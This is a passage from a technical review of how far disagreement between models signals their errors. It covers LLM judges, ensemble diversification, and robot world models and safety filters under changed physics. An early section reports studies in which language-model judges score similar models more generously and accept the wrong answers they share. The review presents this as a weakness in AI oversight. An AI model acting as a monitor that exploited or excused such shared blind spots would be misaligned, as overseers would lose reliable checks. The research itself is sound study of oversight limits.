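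Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard, and models with the same architecture did so by about the same amount. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also shared wrong answers more often, by 5 points on the larger leaderboard and 13.5 on the smaller one, with the other measured factors held constant.

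Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more detailed measure, CAPA. It has the same form as $\kappa$ but uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer option $o$. Over a set $D$ of questions, the observed agreement is

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x).$$

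The chance level is calculated for two independent models that have the same average probability on the correct answer and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. If two models are certain of different wrong answers, the question adds nothing to this sum, whereas the original $\kappa$ counts it as agreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and switching to Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer architecture behind most language models, did not seem enough to avoid it.

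Both studies rely on an answer key to identify errors. When the key is wrong, accurate models "err" together by giving the right answer, and these questions account for more of the remaining errors as models improve. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so random guessing is a weak baseline. Shared errors can still be harmful, but both problems could make the trend look stronger than it is. The studies also predate the models in use in late 2026.

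Shared errors cause problems when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of a smaller related model's answers as correct and 67% of an unrelated model's, although the unrelated model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one.

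### Confident errors that another model exposes

A second model can reveal some of the first model's errors even when their errors are correlated. Suppose the second model correctly answers 30% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the rest. It then repeats 42% of the first model's errors and gives a different answer on the other 58%. If the first model gives the same wrong answer each time, comparing its repeated answers would catch none of these errors.

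Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether such contradictions occur where they are needed. They used five models of similar size from different companies on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation. For each question, they measured how similar a model's answers were to one another ($S_{\text{self}}$) and to the other models' answers ($S_{\text{cross}}$). This gives three scores:

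$$U_{\text{self}}=1-S_{\text{self}},\qquad U_{\text{cross}}=S_{\text{self}}-S_{\text{cross}},\qquad U_{\text{total}}=1-S_{\text{cross}}.$$

A model that repeats one answer might have a self-similarity of 0.95. If its similarity to the others is 0.40, the scores are 0.05, 0.55 and a total of 0.60. The answer seems safe if judged only by the model's own consistency, but the high total is a warning that it may be wrong.

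Hamidieh and colleagues then examined the 5% of cases in which the models were most self-consistent. Cross-model disagreement was still significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so it detected some confident errors that self-consistency missed. With the same number of sampled answers, using the total instead of self-consistency raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. On a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

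Disagreement between models was often a poor signal of error by itself. When the researchers rejected the 20% of trivia answers with the highest uncertainty, the accuracy of the rest was 69.0% using self-consistency, 61.8% using cross-model disagreement and 70.2% using their total. Cross-model disagreement worked best when a question had one correct answer that every model would phrase similarly. Two good summaries of an article can differ widely, so disagreement between them is weak evidence of error.

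Another language model decided which answers were correct, and this could make the results look better than they are. Given the bias that Goel and colleagues found, the judge may accept wrong answers that many models share. Models also disagree little on those answers, so the method would rate them as reliable, and the evaluation would wrongly count that rating as correct.

*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on disagreement alone. Bernardino and Aparicio simulated a classifier ensemble with human reviewers who could check only 10% of cases. The share of errors caught was 13 to 65 percentage points lower when cases were ranked by disagreement than when they were ranked by the entropy of the average prediction, which already includes disagreement along with each member's own doubt. A score that made further use of the spread between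 members gained at most 3.7 points.

They also prove a limit on what the spread can add. In their model, all members share some ambiguity about a case, with variance $s^2$, and each adds noise of its own. The noise has variance $\tau_0^2$ in ordinary cases and $\tau_1^2$ in shifted ones. For an ensemble of $M$ members that averages its raw scores, knowing the spread changes the estimated chance of error by at most

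$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2-\tau_0^2)}{M s^2}.$$

With $s=0.5$, $\tau_0=0.3$ and $\tau_1=0.9$, the limit falls from 22 percentage points for an ensemble of three members to 1.3 for one of fifty. A larger ensemble makes shifted cases easier to recognise, but it also averages out the noise that made them risky.

In these simulations, confidence works well partly because errors cluster near the decision boundary. Bernardino and Aparicio acknowledge that real ensembles may share systematic errors, which they did not model.

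### Training models to disagree

Researchers have tried to build the missing variety into an ensemble. *Random prior functions* do this by adding a fixed network with random weights to each member. If $g_m$ is the fixed network and $f_m$ the trainable one, member $m$ predicts

$$f_m(x)+\beta\,g_m(x).$$

Training adjusts $f_m$ until the sum fits the data. Away from the data, nothing makes $f_m$ cancel the fixed network, so the members tend to diverge. The method needs no unlabelled data, but the designers choose $\beta$, which largely determines how strongly the members disagree. The fixed networks can respond differently to a new friction value even though friction never varied in training, but only if the robot's model takes friction as an input.

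D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, penalises agreement directly. It trains one model, $h_1$, in the usual way. A second model, $h_2$, then learns to fit the same labelled data $D$ while disagreeing with $h_1$ on a set of unlabelled, unfamiliar inputs $D_{\text{ood}}$:

$$\min_{h_2}\ \frac1N\Big(\sum_{(x,y)\in D}L(h_2(x),y)+\alpha\sum_{\tilde x\in D_{\text{ood}}}A_{\tilde x}(h_1,h_2)\Big).$$

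Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $N$ is the number of labelled examples and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With two labels, and with $p_i$ as the probability that model $i$ gives to label 1, the penalty is

$$A_{\tilde x}(h_1,h_2)=-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

If both models give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20. The average prediction is then 0.5, which favors neither label, even though each model is confident.

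Pagliardini and colleagues prove that training a second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled data can make it use a different feature. In their setting, colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, and the first model uses only colour. The unlabelled data contain the combinations of colour and shape that never occurred in training. When an input has the colour of class 1 and the shape of class 0, the first model predicts 1, so the second must predict 0. For the reverse combination, the second must predict 1, so its predictions match the shape in both cases.

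In experiments, this often helped a great deal with accuracy on changed images. The table compares ordinary training with the better of two D-BAT models, chosen by its accuracy on validation data:

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test distribution | D-BAT, unlabelled images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress, beside a digit that predicted the answer only in training | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
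| Car or truck, beside such a digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Waterbird or landbird | 86.0% | 88.7% | – |

The first two tasks are built around simplicity bias, which makes ordinary networks rely only on the digit. D-BAT also reduced overconfidence. When it was trained on five classes of CIFAR-10, with the other five as unlabelled data, most of its top probabilities on CIFAR-100 images were below 0.7, while an ordinary ensemble gave many above 0.9. Its accuracy was slightly lower (91.2% compared with 92%).

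Whether D-BAT works depends on the choice of unlabelled data. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can keep using colour on the training images and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT then fails to produce diverse features.

DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", also needs unlabelled data from the new setting. According to Pagliardini and colleagues, it minimises the mutual information between pairs of predictors, so that knowing one model's answer doesn't help predict another's. Two such models would still agree on half of all cases if each used both labels equally often, whereas D-BAT pushes models towards disagreeing on every case.

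*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for unlabelled data by applying D-BAT's penalty to the training images, with more weight on those the ensemble gets wrong. An image's weight is its loss divided by the square of the average loss in its batch. Late in training, with an average loss of 0.5, an image with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8 and one with a loss of 0.1 gets 0.4. Weights are lower early in training, when average losses are high. To save computation, the method compares one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers of a large pretrained network.

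Rubinstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five models on ImageNet. Some rows below use the confidence of the average prediction as the detector. The others use a diversity score, which takes the highest probability that any member gives to each label and adds these up over all labels.

| Model and score | AUROC, new kinds of object | AUROC, slightly corrupted images | Accuracy on familiar images |
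|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, confidence | 0.909 | 0.615 | 85.4% |
| Different seeds, confidence | 0.911 | 0.619 | 85.5% |
| Different seeds, diversity | 0.589 | 0.565 | 85.5% |
| Different training settings, confidence | 0.923 | 0.642 | 85.5% |
| DivDis, diversity | 0.939 | 0.600 | 85.2% |
| D-BAT, diversity | 0.939 | 0.599 | 85.2% |
| Scalable diversification, diversity | 0.941 | 0.681 | 82.9% or 1.0% |

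Networks that differed only in their random seeds barely improved on a single model's confidence, and their diversity was a poor detector. Training the networks to disagree made their diversity useful, but the gain over a single model was only 0.03 for new objects and 0.07 for slight corruption.

The last row gives results from two different ensembles. The one that detected new objects was 82.9% accurate on familiar images, and the one that detected corruption was 1.0% accurate. Its members gave five different answers to almost every familiar image, so it could only be used as a detector alongside a separate classifier. Rubinstein and colleagues report the ensemble that performed best on each kind of novelty, a choice an engineer couldn't make without knowing which kind to expect.

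### What the members have to read

These methods all change how models use their inputs, but none can restore information that the inputs lack. Similarly, Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if several models share a fixed encoder that has discarded a feature, none of them can use it. Scalable diversification also keeps most of its network fixed, but that network had learned from a much broader collection of images than ImageNet's thousand classes. When the models could differ in two trainable layers instead of one, the AUROC for new objects rose from 0.928 to 0.941.

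The robot's case resembles the colour and shape example. On the training floor, the pusher's contact and the block's recent motion occur together, so a model that sees several frames could use either to predict the block's next movement. When the block keeps sliding without contact, an ensemble member that relies on contact would predict that it stops, and one that relies on recent motion would predict that it keeps going.

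D-BAT could in principle produce such a pair, but it would need unlabelled recordings in which contact and motion don't occur together, and the original simulator never generates these. Scalable diversification would make the members disagree about the hardest pushes in the simulator, such as glancing hits on a corner, but contact and motion occur together in those too. Engineers could create suitable recordings by varying the friction, but only if they thought to do so. Even then, the pair's disagreement could distinguish the two floors only after the block had started to move.

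## Experiments with world models when the physics changes

A planner needs its warning before the block moves, while it is still comparing imagined pushes. Since 2020, an ensemble of dynamics models has been the usual source of that warning. Two methods from that year, MOReL and MOPO, introduced the pattern for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. MOReL ends an imagined rollout with a penalty once its models disagree by more than a threshold. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate $u(s,a)$ from the predicted reward $\hat r(s,a)$:

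$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

MOPO's uncertainty estimate was the largest variance predicted by any member of its ensemble, but many later methods use the disagreement between members. Researchers have since applied the idea to world models that learn from images. Some reward uncertainty instead of penalizing it, so that an agent seeks out unfamiliar situations to learn from them.

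### A filter that avoids unfamiliar actions

The best results for this approach come from UNISafe, a safety filter that replaces a robot's proposed action with a safer one when the action would lead to failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, begin with a simulated car and a world model trained on data that never show the car entering a dangerous region. When the model predicted the result of driving in, it showed the car jumping to a safe position in the next frame, so a filter that checked only the predicted outcome would have approved the manoeuvre.

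UNISafe therefore scores the transition, meaning the current state together with the action. An ensemble of $K$ small networks, usually five, predicts the next *latent state*, the list of numbers with which the world model represents a scene. Each member's prediction $\hat f_k$ is a bell curve. The uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k\hat f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H(\hat f_k).$$

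$H$ is the Rényi entropy, a variant of entropy that has an exact formula here. The difference measures disagreement relative to the noise that the members predict. If two members' predictions differ by 1 millimetre and both predict noise of 10 millimetres, $u$ is about 0.001. If both predict noise of 0.1 millimetres, $u$ is 0.69, the maximum for two members that predict equal noise.

The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from *conformal prediction*, a way of choosing cut-offs from held-out data. For each of 100 familiar trajectories in one task, Seo and colleagues found the level that 95% of its uncertainty values stayed below. They set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these levels. A new trajectory from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance of staying below $\epsilon$ on at least 95% of its steps. Like other thresholds set on familiar data, this one limits only false alarms.

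The filter then treats high uncertainty as a kind of failure. If $\ell_{\text{known}}$ is negative in failures that the training data show, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant, the safety margin and the value of a state are

$$\ell=\min\{\ell_{\text{known}},\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},\qquad V(z_t)=\min\big\{\ell(z_t),\ \max_a V(z_{t+1})\big\}.$$

A negative $V$ means that even the best actions lead to a known failure or to a transition that the ensemble can't predict. The filter can therefore intervene several steps before either happens.

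In the car simulation, the filter was 94% accurate, averaged over safe and unsafe states, although the training data contained no failures. A density estimate based on the latent state alone scored 77% because it accepted 44% of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 made the filter accept 57% of the unsafe states.

A harder test asked a simulated arm to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each version from 1,000 random starting conditions:

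| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and spread of the members' average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and $u$ as defined above | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Adding $u$ cut failures by a third compared with a filter for known failures. The simpler measure of spread prevented slightly more failures, but it interrupted the arm so often that fewer attempts succeeded. On a real arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. Fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. UNISafe kept working when a block changed colour, but halted when the scene looked very different from its training data.

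None of these tests changed the laws of motion. The dangers were unfamiliar positions, actions or images, so the ensemble's inputs were themselves unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. A slippery floor violates the second assumption.

### A slippery floor that looks the same

Khan and Šiljak tested that case with a block-pushing robot that uses DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen DINOv2 image encoder. A predictor takes three recent frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the next action, and predicts the next latent state. Information about the block comes only from the images. They trained three predictors with the same architecture, each on its own random sample of 4,000 episodes, and used the spread between their predictions as the uncertainty estimate.

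Errors in latent space are hard to interpret, so the experiments also use a *probe*, a small network trained to convert a latent state into the block's position. The physical error is the distance in pixels between the position the probe reads from the predicted latent state and the true position in the simulator. Each of 200 rollouts ran twice with the same start and actions, once with a change partway through and once without.

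When the predictors work in imagination from a single real frame, a later change in friction can't affect their disagreement. The main comparison therefore uses a more favourable mode, in which the ensemble predicts one step ahead from the last three real frames. The figures below are ratios to the unchanged run:

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
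| Friction between pusher and block, from 0 to 2 | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Shove of 80 pixels, at the moment it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| New lighting, same physics | None | × 1.13 |

With the alarm threshold set to flag 5% of unchanged rollouts, ensemble disagreement flagged only 2% of rollouts on the slippery floor, although the prediction residual there rose to 2.08 times its normal level. The lighting change raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The ensemble could not have predicted the shove, but two steps later, with the displaced block in its input, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its usual level.

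The probe is imprecise, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels against a median prediction error of 7.9. But when Khan and Šiljak compared the predicted position with the probe's reading of the real frame, which cancels any error common to both readings, the increase on the slippery floor was slightly larger, at 3.04 times. A separate set of tests with different fixed levels of friction failed this check, so Khan and Šiljak do not count it as evidence.

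### Why disagreement fell

Disagreement normally rises with the distance the block moves. The rank correlation is 0.57, where 1 means that two quantities put the cases in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The block moved about twice as far per step on the slippery floor, so disagreement should have risen. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps on which the block moved equally far, disagreement was 14% to 45% lower on the slippery floor.

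Their argument that ensemble spread reflects how common an input is explains why changed physics need not raise disagreement, but not why disagreement fell. It may have fallen because a block on the slippery floor can move far without being pushed. On the training floor, a block that moves far is being pushed, and the result of a push is fairly hard to predict. Predictors that ignore the sliding block's motion would treat it as a block that nothing is pushing, one of the easiest cases in their training data, and would agree that it stays where it is.

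To test whether the predictors ignore motion, Khan and Šiljak first checked that the encoder preserves the relevant information. A small classifier, trained on frames from both floors, distinguished the two floors from the same three-frame latent inputs with an AUROC of 0.77. Unlike the classifier, the ensemble had no examples of the slippery floor, and the classifier may have used differences in where the block ended up as well as in how it moved. Still, the frozen features contained some evidence of the change.

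They then altered the input history. In one version, they replaced both earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all visible motion but left the scene intact. In another, they took the earlier frames from a different rollout. They ran the test on their three predictors and on the fully trained predictor that DINO-WM's developers had released.

Removing the motion made almost no difference, even on the slippery floor, where the block typically travelled 46 pixels across the three frames. The released predictor's latent error fell by 2.5%, and the other three predictors' errors rose by 1.7% to 2.8%. Substituting frames from another rollout raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore use the earlier frames, but almost entirely for information about what is in the scene, not how it is moving. Disagreement rose by 5% without motion and by 24% to 28% with frames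 from another rollout.

This happens because the block never moves without contact in the training data, so the current frame and the next action nearly determine what follows. A predictor can therefore fit the data very well without learning to use the block's velocity.

### Would a more varied ensemble help?

Khan and Šiljak expect that it would not. New starting weights change how members extrapolate from the information they use, but none of the three uses the block's motion. Because the motion never affects their predictions, no statistic computed from those predictions alone can recover it.

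This is convincing for an ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds, but less so for methods that change which inputs the members depend on. For example, the fixed networks in random prior functions would respond to differences between frames, and training would not cancel that response for a block sliding without contact. Khan and Šiljak list a test with randomised priors and different encoders as a next step, so their expectation is still untested.

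They propose a predictor that infers the dynamics from recent history. Some legged robots already estimate friction and payload from about half a second of movement. They say training the block-pusher on many levels of friction would very likely fix this failure, but the next unfamiliar world would differ in something else the simulator had held constant.

### Disagreement over imagined rollouts

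On the training floor, the ensemble's disagreement tracked its one-step prediction errors reasonably well. It had a rank correlation of 0.56 with physical error and identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. Part of the correlation came from recognising moving blocks, but it was still 0.41 after Khan and Šiljak controlled for motion. A robot could use this signal to find pushes that are hard to predict under familiar physics.

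Disagreement tracked error less well over the longer horizons that planners use, and by step 15 of an imagined rollout the correlation between them had fallen to 0.22. Pooling all the steps makes disagreement look like a better estimate of error than it is, because both grow with time. A count of the steps taken ranked the pooled errors about as well, even though it can't help a planner choose between two rollouts of the same length.

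Disagreement was also a poor guide to error when actions were unfamiliar, even though the ensemble receives actions as input. By step 10, unfamiliar actions had raised physical error to 2.6 times its normal level but disagreement to only 1.2 times. By step 50, disagreement was lower than for familiar actions.

The evidence comes from one task and one world model. The ensemble had only three members, trained for about 5% as many steps as the released predictor, and their errors on held-out data were more than twice as large. Better training could change the alarm rates. The finding about motion is more secure because it also holds for the released predictor.

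*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way for imagined rollouts to go wrong. The researchers studied recurrent world models of the Dreamer family, the type that UNISafe uses, on four simulated tasks such as running and balancing a pole. They estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of five networks. From starting states with very low or very high disagreement, they rolled the model out for 50 steps and executed the same actions in the simulator. They used a decoder to convert the latent states into body positions for comparison.

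When predictions started from unfamiliar states, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in body position kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*, a tendency of the model to return to latent states that are common in its training data. For example, if a prediction starts with a runner that has stumbled, the model may predict normal running a few steps later, which every ensemble member can continue, while the runner in the simulator is still on the ground.

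The model also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator, possibly because the familiar states came mostly from successful behaviour. A planner that relied on these rollouts would overestimate the rewards of its plans, with little disagreement to indicate the error. When the model received real observations at each step, its reward predictions were accurate and its errors from unfamiliar starting states were smaller.

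For contrast, Berger and colleagues examined an ensemble that works directly on joint positions and velocities. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high. They call this comparison qualitative because it rests on two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts. Their choice of starting states may also exaggerate the drop in disagreement, because states picked for unusually high disagreement tend to show less of it afterwards, whatever the model does. This selection effect can't explain the results from familiar starts, where disagreement stayed low while the error grew.

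UNISafe is partly protected against the attractor because its value function takes the minimum along a path, so a single uncertain transition counts against the path even if the model later returns to familiar states. This doesn't help when errors accumulate without any uncertain transition.

The attractor may be specific to certain architectures. Khan and Šiljak did not reproduce it in their non-recurrent model, where disagreement kept rising roughly linearly over 50 steps and became a worse guide to which rollouts were wrong. In both studies, disagreement would give a planner little help late in a rollout, but a remedy for the attractor would not necessarily help a model like DINO-WM.

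### Feature errors and physical errors

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested several world models, including five predictors that share a frozen DINOv2 encoder, much as in DINO-WM. Their predicted trajectories moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, as they would if the training data acted as an attractor, but the results did not show the full pattern that Vakalis had specified in advance.

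When a trained controller chose the actions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in predicted features. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. This supports the finding that disagreement is most informative close to the training data. But the correlation for random actions does not show whether disagreement was higher overall than under the controller, so we can't tell from it whether an alarm based on disagreement would have gone off.

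The 0.678 figure is also for errors in features, and Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement ranks latent errors much better than physical ones. An ensemble's disagreement can therefore be a good estimate of its training loss but a poor indicator of error in the block's predicted position.

Vakalis combined disagreement with distance from the training data, giving them equal weight. This slightly improved the ranking for the frozen-encoder predictors but slightly worsened it for two other types of world model, where the correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388. Distance alone did much worse for those two types, at 0.521 and 0.140. These results favour disagreement alone as a default, although they come from only one formula and one task.

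World models can mispredict the effects of actions even when the physics has not changed. Vakalis started a simulated running robot from the same state with different actions and compared the real effect on its speed after five steps with the effect the world model predicted. Vakalis scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assuming the action has no effect.

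For three versions of a model called LeWorldModel, the current speed could be read from the latent state with an $R^2$ of about 0.6. The imagined effects of actions scored between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than assuming no effect. The method for measuring effects was weak, since even real effects could be read from the frames that followed with an $R^2$ of only 0.13 to 0.20. But the same method did much better on real outcomes than on imagined ones.

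The model's predicted change in features pointed in nearly the right direction overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of that change that encodes speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A detector that measures error across the whole feature vector could therefore miss an error in speed, the one quantity that matters for the task. The five frozen-encoder predictors failed less badly, predicting almost no effect where there was a real one.

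A model can also predict rewards accurately and still perform badly. Vakalis compared five sizes of another released model and found that performance fell as errors in predicted task variables grew, while the error in predicted reward stayed small. The largest model predicted rewards almost as accurately as the best of the five, but it had the largest errors in task variables and its performance collapsed. The comparison covered only five related models on one task, so it can't establish a general rule.

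### Are these failures gaps in the data?

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. They argue that world models go wrong mainly where training data are thin, and that signals from the model itself can reveal those places. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and derived three scores from it, none of which needs an ensemble:

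- **Round-trip error.** They decode a predicted latent state into an image, encode the image again and measure how much the latent state has changed.
- **Instability.** The model generates each prediction by removing noise in several steps, and this score measures how much its estimate shifts between them.
- **Variation between samples.** They repeat the prediction with different random noise and measure the spread.

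All three scores rise when a lot is happening in a scene, as disagreement did for the block, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the typical amount of motion. On about 9,000 held-out clips from familiar tasks, the corrected scores had a rank correlation with rollout quality of about 0.80 in absolute value. Their AUROCs for detecting rollouts that were no better than repeating the last real frame were 0.92 to 0.94.

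Motion probably accounts for much of this. The amount of motion alone reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the same test. In a nearly still scene, repeating the last frame is hard to beat, so the model counts as failing more often. Dividing by a small amount of motion also raises all three scores in those scenes. The evidence for the scores is better on a second kind of failure, in which the model fails to use the actions it receives. The corrected scores reached 0.87 to 0.89 on these failures, compared with 0.80 for motion alone.

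The scores also helped choose new data. Hansen and Wang took the model to ten unseen tasks and collected 50 trajectories for each, favouring actions with a high round-trip error. After retraining, a planner using the model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.276. Retraining on data from experts or human players instead gave 0.362, while data from random actions gave 0.228, which is lower than before retraining. The choice of data therefore mattered, although each score rests on only three episodes per task.

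These findings conflict less with the slippery-floor results than the title suggests. The unseen tasks looked new, and before retraining the model reconstructed their images poorly, which the round-trip error can detect. The slippery floor was also absent from the training data, but its images and actions look well covered. Hansen and Wang would expect data from slippery floors to improve predictions there, as would Khan and Šiljak. The two pairs differ on whether the lack of such data could have been detected from the model, and Hansen and Wang did not test a task whose physics changed while its appearance stayed the same.

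*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) isolates that kind of change in a much simpler world. The agent sees a row of 32 black or white cells and flips one, and a hidden rule then updates the whole row. Test episodes use rules that never occurred in training, but the observations and actions have the same form. A Dreamer-style world model had a one-step prediction error of 0.15 on new rules and 0.12 on familiar ones, and its error grew about fourfold over 16 imagined steps. Its success rate fell from 6.2% to 3.6%.

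Pan tested a controller that represents its uncertainty about the rule directly, but did not measure disagreement. The controller assigns a probability to each candidate rule, updates the probabilities after every step, and favors actions that bring it closer to the goal or help identify the rule. It succeeded in 27.3% of episodes with familiar rules and 20.2% with new ones. This is the kind of inference from history that Khan and Šiljak recommend. It is much easier here than for a robot because a designer can list all 256 possible rules.

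## Detecting a changed world from its observed outcomes

Pan's controller could identify a hidden rule because it observed the outcome of each step. Unlike agreement between models, the prediction residual also uses observed outcomes, so it can expose errors that all the models share. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the residual doubled on the slippery floor while disagreement between the models fell.

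### From a residual to a safety margin

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal build a safety filter around the residual. Like UNISafe, the filter relies on a learned value function $V$, which is negative where failure is unavoidable, and a backup policy takes over when the value of the next state is too low. But $V$ comes from practice inside the world model, so it inherits the model's errors. The filter corrects for this at every step:

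1. The world model predicts the latent state $\hat z_t$, the encoder infers $z_t$ from the new camera images, and the residual is $e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|$.
2. The filter adds $e_t$ to a record of past residuals and chooses a radius $q_{t+1}$ that most of them stay below.
3. It treats every latent state within that radius of the next prediction $\hat z_{t+1}$ as possible, up to a cap $q_{\max}$.
4. It searches this set for the state with the lowest value, $\bar V=\min_z V(z)$.
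5. If $\bar V$ is at or below a threshold, the backup policy acts.

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, and the value falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.5, the worst case is 0.35, and the robot continues. With a radius of 2, the worst case is −0.1, and the backup policy takes over, although the prediction has not changed.

The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a method that Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Ordinary conformal prediction, which sets UNISafe's threshold, keeps its cut-off fixed and assumes that old and new data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A change of floor breaks that assumption. The adaptive version instead corrects its cut-off after every outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, $\lambda$ the step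 size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ equal to 1 if the residual exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

and the next radius is the level that a share $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of the recorded residuals stay below.

Cao and Bansal use a target of 0.2 and a step of 0.05. One miss lowers the parameter from 0.2 to $0.2+0.05\,(0.2-1)=0.16$, so the radius must now cover 84% of past residuals instead of 80%. Five misses in a row lower it to 0, which expands the set to its cap. Fewer misses are enough when the record is short, for example four if the filter has seen only 20 residuals. Each step without a miss raises the parameter by 0.01, so the filter needs four such steps to undo one miss.

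### The coverage bound and its assumptions

Once the parameter reaches zero, the uncapped radius is infinite and no residual can exceed it. The parameter therefore can't fall more than one step below zero, which limits how many misses can accumulate. From this, Gibbs and Candès derive a bound for any number of steps $T$:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

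With Cao and Bansal's settings, the right-hand side is $17/T$, so the miss rate must lie between 3% and 37% over 100 steps and between 18.3% and 21.7% over 1,000. The bound assumes nothing about where the data come from, so it still holds when the floor changes. But it limits only the long-run average, and the misses may cluster just after the change, when a wide margin matters most.

Cao and Bansal cap the radius because distant points in latent space may not correspond to any physical scene, but the cap brings back an assumption. In the simulated-arm experiment, they set the cap by the same procedure as UNISafe's threshold, with levels of 90% within each calibration run and 95% across runs. Under their theorem, residuals then exceed the capped radius on at most $30\%+17/T$ of steps, with a probability of at least 95%. The settings for their real robot give a weaker bound of $45\%+17/T$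 with a probability of 75%.

Both statements require the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. A slippery floor violates this requirement, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can also violate it if the calibration data contain no recoveries. The theorem also limits how often residuals exceed the radius, not how often the robot fails.

### A slippery car, a globe and a tomato

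In their first test, a simulated car drives 1.5 times faster than in training when it enters a slippery zone. UNISafe's ensemble score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, and a map of the score across positions and headings looked the same inside and outside the zone. The latent residual rose sharply on entry, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

A third filter, ACoFi, also failed, although it too uses real observations. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the same adaptive update to how far the safety value after an action falls short of the value predicted for it. In the paper's own tests, this beat a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. In the slippery zone, however, the recomputed value did not fall short for several steps, because the value function had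 been trained in the wrong world and assigned rising safety values to the trajectory. An observation helps only if the monitor compares it with a prediction that the change makes false.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. On familiar data, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. Cao and Bansal then doubled or halved the world model's assumed time step, or fed the model old observations. Under these shifts, the new filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures. UNISafe also stalled often, because it repeatedly classified the scene as unfamiliar and handed control to the backup policy. Cao and Bansal point out that failures are irreversible, whereas an unfinished task leaves the system intact. By that standard, UNISafe's stalling is defensible when toppling the vase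 would do serious harm.

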